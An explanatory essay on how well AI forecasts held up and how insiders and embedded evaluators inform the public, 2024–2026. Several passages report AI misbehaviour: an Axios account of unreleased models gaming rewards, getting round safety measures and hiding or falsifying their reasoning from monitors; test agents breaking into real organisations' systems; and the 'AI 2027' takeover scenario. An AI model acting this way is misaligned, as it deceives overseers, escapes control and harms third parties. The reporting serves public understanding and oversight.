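| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, and doubtful even for Anthropic. |
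| Amodei, March 2025: in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". | March 2026 | Not true of the industry, but "may" leaves room for that. |
| Amodei, March 2025: models "may" become able to help unskilled people make weapons such as biological ones this year. | End of 2025 | Anthropic could no longer rule it out in May 2025. |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025: 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can find novel insights. | End of 2026 | Right. |
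| Amodei, March 2025: models will match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open. He was 70 or 80 per cent confident. |

Amodei made his four forecasts in one conversation, recorded in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His forecast about 90 per cent of code became famous, and people still argue about it, partly because he did not say whose code he meant. The natural reading is that he meant the whole industry's, since he was discussing programming in general.

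On that reading he was clearly wrong. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI wrote about half of Google's new code in the autumn of 2025 and three-quarters by April 2026. In a survey, 1,149 programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

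If he meant only Anthropic, the forecast was closer to correct. In October 2025, a month after it fell due, he indicated that AI was writing 90 per cent of the code there. Redwood Research doubted this claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). But in June the company said that AI had written more than 80 per cent of the new production code it had merged, as Ghosh (2026) reported in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. Because the forecast did not define its measure, its defenders can choose between an engineer's impression and the company's count.

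Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's prediction a year after its writer marked it in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. It concludes that Amodei was not exactly right but had mainly oversimplified. That is fair about the direction of the prediction, but a company that had planned its hiring around September 2025 would have made an expensive mistake.

Amodei's answer was also more qualified than the headlines about it. He said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. At Davos in January 2026 he went further and said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineers' work. The twelve months end in January 2027.

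Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide a better test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the forecast precisely enough for events to prove it wrong, and put its chance of coming true at about 6 per cent. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also employs people who experiment on models, so the disagreement is between a frontier lab and outside researchers rather than between builders and laymen.

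### Does AI make programmers faster?

A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is one of the few cases in which builders, users and outsiders forecast the same measured result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most of which they expected to finish within two hours, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they listed the tasks before the toss, they could not save the easy ones for the AI.

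Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and offered up to $50 for accuracy. The machine-learning experts came from frontier labs and leading universities. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
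| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made these programmers 19 per cent slower, although the programmers, economists and machine-learning experts had all predicted that it would make them faster. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked for companies that build such tools, were no more accurate than the economists. The programmers, who knew their projects well, came closest, but their predictions were far off, and after months of work they still believed that AI had sped them up.

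Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition help explain the mistake. A programmer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never learns how long the other way would have taken. Someone can therefore use a tool daily for months without getting the feedback needed to judge it.

The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers were experts on mature projects with strict standards, so there was less for an AI to improve. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could already be useful in other settings and that later models might help in this one.

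Later models probably do speed programmers up. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, but METR thought the trial probably underestimated the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who valued their AI tools.

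METR judged that AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, but it considered its data very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer describes the effect of AI tools. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because companies continue to rely on similar estimates.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. When asked how much faster AI made their work, the median answer was 3 times. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher because people use AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing before, such as making an elaborate chart that hardly matters to the project.

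METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leaned towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had corrected their estimates accordingly. If so, the published trial improved their judgment of AI in a way that daily use had not. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of the participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

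| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
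| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and much better than those Hypermind's forecasters had made in 2021. But the near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 25 per cent. The median forecast was well below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and too high among those who answered after it.

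Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. The starting figure was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct figure would still have given $19.2 billion, which was far too low. Building AI or following it closely did not prepare people well to forecast how much customers would pay for it.

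The survey also included questions about danger. Participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models:

- **Cyberattacks, from low to medium:** 60 per cent. OpenAI raised the rating.
- **Acting without supervision, from low to medium:** 65 per cent. OpenAI raised the rating.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high:** 30 per cent. OpenAI raised the rating.
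- **Persuasion, from medium to high:** 40 per cent. OpenAI dropped the category, so the question has no answer.

A person who gave the median forecast on weapons would have a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, compared with 0.16 on cyberattacks. Many participants correctly expected that models would not invent new kinds of weapon, but they overlooked the other condition for a high rating, giving real help to people with basic training. Biologists and superforecasters made a similar mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. All four questions depended on a company's judgment of its own products, and the persuasion question shows that the company can also remove the rating scale.

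Epoch AI did not compare experienced practitioners with everyone else, so the survey cannot show whether building AI helped people forecast. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected this later. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are therefore weak evidence that someone's view of the next decade is right.

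### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two essays published in April 2025 set out opposite views of the next decade. In "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and superhuman agents become able to seize control from people. In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast.

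The essays do not set builders against outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor are academic computer scientists, and Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, not on training models. The summary of "AI 2027" that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum does, however, list "experience at OpenAI" among the things the work is based on, along with trends, war games and earlier forecasting successes.

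"AI 2027" contains many predictions with dates, and its writers have checked them. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, they estimated that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue at the leading lab had reached 80 per cent of the predicted level, but AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17 per cent of what they had expected by then. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction account for much of the overall figure, according to Second Thoughts. The research speed-up matters most because the rest of the scenario depends on it.

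"AI as Normal Technology" is harder to score because it gives few dates, and 18 months is too short to disprove a forecast about decades. Its central claim, that gains in capability reach the economy slowly, has some support. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made programmers more productive, but the companies' output did not rise to match. Agents wrote more code than people could easily check, so reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of obstacle in mind.

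Revenue growth is evidence against slow adoption, because a technology that spreads slowly does not usually increase its makers' sales nearly fivefold in a year. The two Millennium Prize proofs came in mathematics, where a capability can produce results without having to go through slow-moving institutions. So far "AI 2027" has been more accurate about what AI can do, and "AI as Normal Technology" has been more accurate about how quickly firms turn it into output. Nothing has yet tested their disagreement about whether people will lose control of AI.

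### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees much the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

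The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The employees expected faster progress from there. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the groups seemed to have similar views of how AI would affect the economy.

Employees may expect more because they have seen unreleased models, or because people who expect a lot from AI apply to work at Anthropic. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The two Millennium Prize proofs appeared within about three months of the survey and favour the employees' answer, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

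Their estimates of time saved deserve more caution. Fifty-nine per cent of staff said that a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of members of the public who use AI at work. The programmers in METR's first trial were also sure that AI had made them faster. Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model. The median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1 per cent in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4 per cent. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. The public's answers were still optimistic, since 5.4 per cent is about twice the economy's usual growth rate.

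### The forecasts people remember

People still discuss Kokotajlo's essay and Yudkowsky's wager because they turned out well. Such successes are weaker evidence than they look when many people make predictions and readers remember only the best. If 200 people each publish ten forecasts that are no better than coin tosses, each person has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting nine or more right, so about two of them will do so by luck. Kokotajlo's predictions were much more specific than coin tosses, and luck alone is unlikely to explain their success. But nobody has collected the other scenarios that people wrote in 2021 and graded them in the same way.

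Failures can be just as memorable, as Amodei's forecast about code shows. A complete list protects against both kinds of selection. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, publishes all its predictions with its own grades. Of 57 that it sorts by topic, 30 were right, 8 partly right and 19 wrong. Many of the failures were early rather than mistaken. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become part of the trade war between America and China. This counted as a miss after one year but had come true by 2022.

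Only 3 of those 57 predictions concern safety. Forecasters prefer questions with clear answers, and a benchmark score is much easier to verify than an injury, a fraud or a near miss. In Steinhardt's contest, resistance to deliberately altered pictures was the only measure related to safety, and the only one on which progress was slower than forecast.

The few other forecasts about harm err in different directions. Kokotajlo expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has detected, and the AI Digest participants expected less help with weapons than OpenAI later reported.

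## Insider testimony and outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

The forecaster who sat out a question in Steinhardt's contest already knew GPT-4's score. He knew it through access, and using that knowledge would have taken no skill at forecasting or machine learning. People at frontier labs may have skill from building AI systems, and may also have access to facts that outsiders can't see, such as how an unreleased model behaves or which safety tests a team skipped. Someone may have only one of these, such as a retired engineer who no longer has access or a company lawyer who lacks the technical skill.

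People without an expert's skill have to trust the expert's judgment, but any competent person can check the facts an insider reveals if they can see the same records. Since 2024, lab staff have argued with their employers over whether they may reveal such facts, and outside researchers have begun going into the labs to look for themselves.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", had refused, expecting to give up about $1.7 million. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the promise.

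On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to:

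- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their shares;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- let staff criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

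OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline.

The letter mentioned extinction, but its demands depended only on the signers' access to information. The same demands would be just as useful to an employee who thought the company was exaggerating its models' abilities. Until May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former OpenAI employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed an exit agreement.

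### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

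Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

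Coxon's best-known claim was that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He was well placed to know his colleagues' opinions, and Hubinger and Marks largely confirmed the claim, though Hubinger's own figure covers a longer period, up to 2036. Coxon revealed no hidden facts about a model. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to. His post is therefore good evidence of what many lab staff believe, but it adds little to the case that they are right.

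Most of the colleagues who agreed with him stayed. In a Financial Times interview that The Bhutanese reposted, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people assumed the race would go on without them and tried to make their own part of it safer. Counting resignations therefore underestimates concern inside a lab. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, although people can want such tools without expecting extinction.

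The post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Fortune (2026) linked its reach to a change in public mood that had begun months earlier, when a majority of Americans turned against new data centres. In one poll, 77 per cent of respondents were worried about electricity prices. Readers who were already angry about their power bills had a reason to share the post that was unrelated to Coxon's evidence. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what the public should do.

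The companies responded within weeks. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. At the end of the month the leading companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Besides Coxon's post, the companies were under pressure because their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that summer.

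### Josh Marshall's search for "reliable narrators"

Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the alarm as the kind of novice Goldman had in mind. He said he lacked the knowledge to settle the question and was looking for people he could trust. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he recommended Marcus as a knowledgeable sceptic. Marcus has been right about many faults in language models but wrong about how fast they would improve, so he was a better guide to some of Marshall's questions than to others.

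On 17 September, Marshall objected in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that many of the people warning about AI came from three overlapping movements: effective altruism; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the "rationalists", a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Coxon spent formative years among London's rationalists. Marshall found the popular versions of these ideas absurd, but warned readers not to conclude from this that AI was safe.

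In October he added that the same movements were everywhere among both the people developing AI and those raising the alarm. A citizen who distrusts the companies and turns to their critics may therefore end up with the same circle. A friend then sent him a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US government. He thought its recommendations were sensible, but found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Toby Ord and institutes close to them. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* he concluded that he did not know who the reliable narrators were.

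Marshall had identified the problem that Goldman describes. If RAND's researchers would have repeated the movement's claims whether or not they were true, their agreement adds no evidence. But footnotes show where researchers found an argument, not whether they checked it. RAND's support counts as evidence if its staff would have rejected a bad argument, and Marshall did not investigate whether they would have. The circle is also less united than he suggested, since MacAskill has publicly criticised Yudkowsky's central comparison with evolution.

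His low opinion of these writers' ethics is a fair reason not to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, but it is a poor guide to how a machine will behave. To judge a machine's behavior, a novice does better to look for evidence that the movement neither produced nor relayed, such as logs of what AI agents have done.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that employees were arguing over whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Some thought the problem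 was fixable. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests. The report's sources said that more capable models get better at earning this reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. To monitor models, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write down before they act, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

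OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said the company had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, denied what the employees had said about the models.

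The report contains more from inside the labs than Coxon's post did, but readers can check less of it. The two dozen sources may all have seen the same few test results, or heard about them from the same colleagues. Mills describes them as familiar with the debates, which could include lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers. Their claim that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones does have outside support, since an unreleased version of Claude had just helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. No comparable public result confirms that the models hide their reasoning as often, or as deliberately, as the sources fear.

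### Knowledge, ideology or marketing

Lab staff may be alarmed by what they have seen, or they may have brought the worry with them from a movement that teaches it. Alternatively, the companies may find the warnings useful for selling products and influencing regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, favours the last explanation. He argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, the reverse of what American cigarette companies did in 1953, when they responded to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research.

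Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the argument before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which counts against his account of its origin, but the companies could still have found a use for it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, also a sceptic, has talked to people connected with the labs and come to believe that their faith in a superhuman future is sincere and drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

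The explanations lead to different expectations:

| What to look at | If staff know something | If they share an ideology | If it is marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the worry began | After seeing particular results | Before joining the lab | When the company wanted attention or a favour |
| Who is most worried | People who have worked with the strongest models, whatever their background | People from the movement, whatever they have seen | People with the most to gain from a higher share price |
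| What happens when a warning is costly | The warnings continue | The warnings continue | The warnings soften or stop |
| What outsiders find in the records | The specific problems that staff described | Little beyond arguments already in print | Models less capable or less troubling than advertised |

Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. Michael I. Jordan has complained that researchers who resign already have their stock options, but for Coxon this is true only of the equity he still holds in OpenAI. Coxon had just told an enormous audience that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, which under the exit agreements of 2024 could have put that equity at risk. Marketing more plausibly explains what some chief executives tell investors.

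Telling knowledge from ideology is harder, because both produce sincere warnings. For example, Marks remarked that senior staff worry more. This may be because they know more, but they also joined earlier, when a young safety-minded company may have recruited mostly from the movement, and they probably own more shares.

Suppose a lab has 100 employees with a background in the movement and 100 without. In the first group 80 per cent are worried, in the second 20 per cent, and seniority makes no difference within either. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second are senior, the number of worried people among the 100 senior staff is:

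*0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68*

Among the 100 junior staff it is:

*0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32*

Senior staff would be more than twice as likely to worry, although nothing they had seen at work had changed anyone's mind. A lab could test whether what people see at work changes their minds by asking them how worried they are when they join and again after they have worked with an unreleased model, then comparing their answers with those of similar colleagues who have not. No lab appears to have published such a survey.

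Even a clear answer would explain only why people hold the belief, not whether it is true, since someone may have joined the movement because its argument was sound. The last row of the table comes closest to testing the warnings, and that test requires outsiders who can see the records.

### Two readings of the summer's break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of real organisations while the agents' developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models.

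LeCun blamed the people who had built the test environments. According to Constantin, he called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. In his view the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Marks had written that nobody asked them to do it. Both can be true, since the developers had asked the agents to succeed in a security exercise, not to attack a real company.

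In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* supported LeCun on one point. The models had been given instructions that described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

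A properly sealed environment would have stopped the break-ins, so LeCun is right about prevention, but that does not show that the models behaved acceptably. Researchers could test this by putting several models in the same faulty environment, with the same instructions and the same signs that the targets were real. If every model carried on, the instructions would be the most likely cause. If only some stopped to ask, the difference would have to come from the models.

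LeCun could not know from his long experience with neural networks what these agents had noticed before they acted. Anthropic's staff could read the logs, but they were judging their own product and had conflicting interests. Selling a model after calling it reckless is embarrassing, but blaming the model takes some attention away from the engineers who left it connected.

The incidents show how agents behave, but they are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. An agent that ignores signs of real harm has a dangerous fault, but it differs from the machine Bostrom describes, which behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Newport concludes that people should expect more trouble of this kind, not a catastrophe. LeCun's remedy also has to keep working as agents improve, which the employees who spoke to Mills doubted it would.

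### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside evaluators could not have caught the Hugging Face problem by the usual method. Companies had often given them a finished model shortly before release, but this problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test, and some risks depend on how a company monitors the systems its own staff use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion because it would be one of the organisations doing the work, but the point about timing is easy to verify.

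On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving such access to a six-person team from METR. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can mislead, and to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions.

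OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly disclose the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

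Several safety researchers thought this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something awkward to report would probably keep quiet. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

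| Assessment | What the evaluators examine | What the company may do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, for Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither. |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data, with about fifteen staff interviews | Redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
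| Apollo Research at OpenAI (begun November 2026) | Models in training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Redact confidential information and request a delay. |
| Transluce at OpenAI (begun November 2026) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redact confidential information and request a delay. |

The formal terms are a poor guide to how much reaches the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older, weaker terms, and it came out without redactions, but they had seen only one document. When METR's staff saw much more material, it included much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

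### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer bears on how soon much more capable systems will arrive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

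METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, which combines benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

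METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the various causes simply add together, Anthropic's pace without help from AI would be:

*2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the earlier rate*

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

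Anthropic said it redacted the material to keep other developers from speeding up too. That is a reasonable safety motive, but a company protecting its lead would want the same thing, so an outsider cannot tell which motive decided any particular cut. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. Full publication might therefore have left readers better informed but still in disagreement.

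METR's most useful discovery came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report.

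The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader who knew only that the figure was below 2 could as easily have assumed it was 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". An outsider without access could not have seen the private estimate, and an employee would have needed permission to reveal it, or the courage to break confidentiality.

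In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

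### Access without employment

An evaluator who has access but doesn't work for the company seems to avoid both the charge of ignorance made against outside critics and the charge of self-interest made against practitioners.

The charge of ignorance is much weaker against METR's team, who read internal data, questioned staff and found something that the published report had left out. They lack the tacit knowledge of people who train frontier models, but checking a company's figures against its claims takes different skills, which METR has practised for years. However, they could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and an evaluator limited to an agreed scope may never learn what lies outside it.

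Payment and shares are the easiest interests to remove, and METR took neither. It still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company can decline to invite it back. The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates METR's independence and power. Examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot dismiss them, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. METR cannot order changes, though it can publish its findings, which examiners usually cannot do. So far its dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public version.

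Marshall's objection still applies despite all of this. Many evaluators come from the same small community as the people they evaluate, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Neither a contract that forbids equity nor a building pass changes the beliefs they arrived with. However, METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is some evidence against the suspicion that such evaluators always find what they fear.

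A check would be more convincing if people with opposite expectations read the same logs, including a security specialist with no ties to the movement and a sceptic who shares LeCun's view of the break-ins. Anthropic has taken small steps towards a wider mix of reviewers. It has engaged the consulting firm Accenture, although the two companies also do business together, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose own systems were affected by an escaped test.
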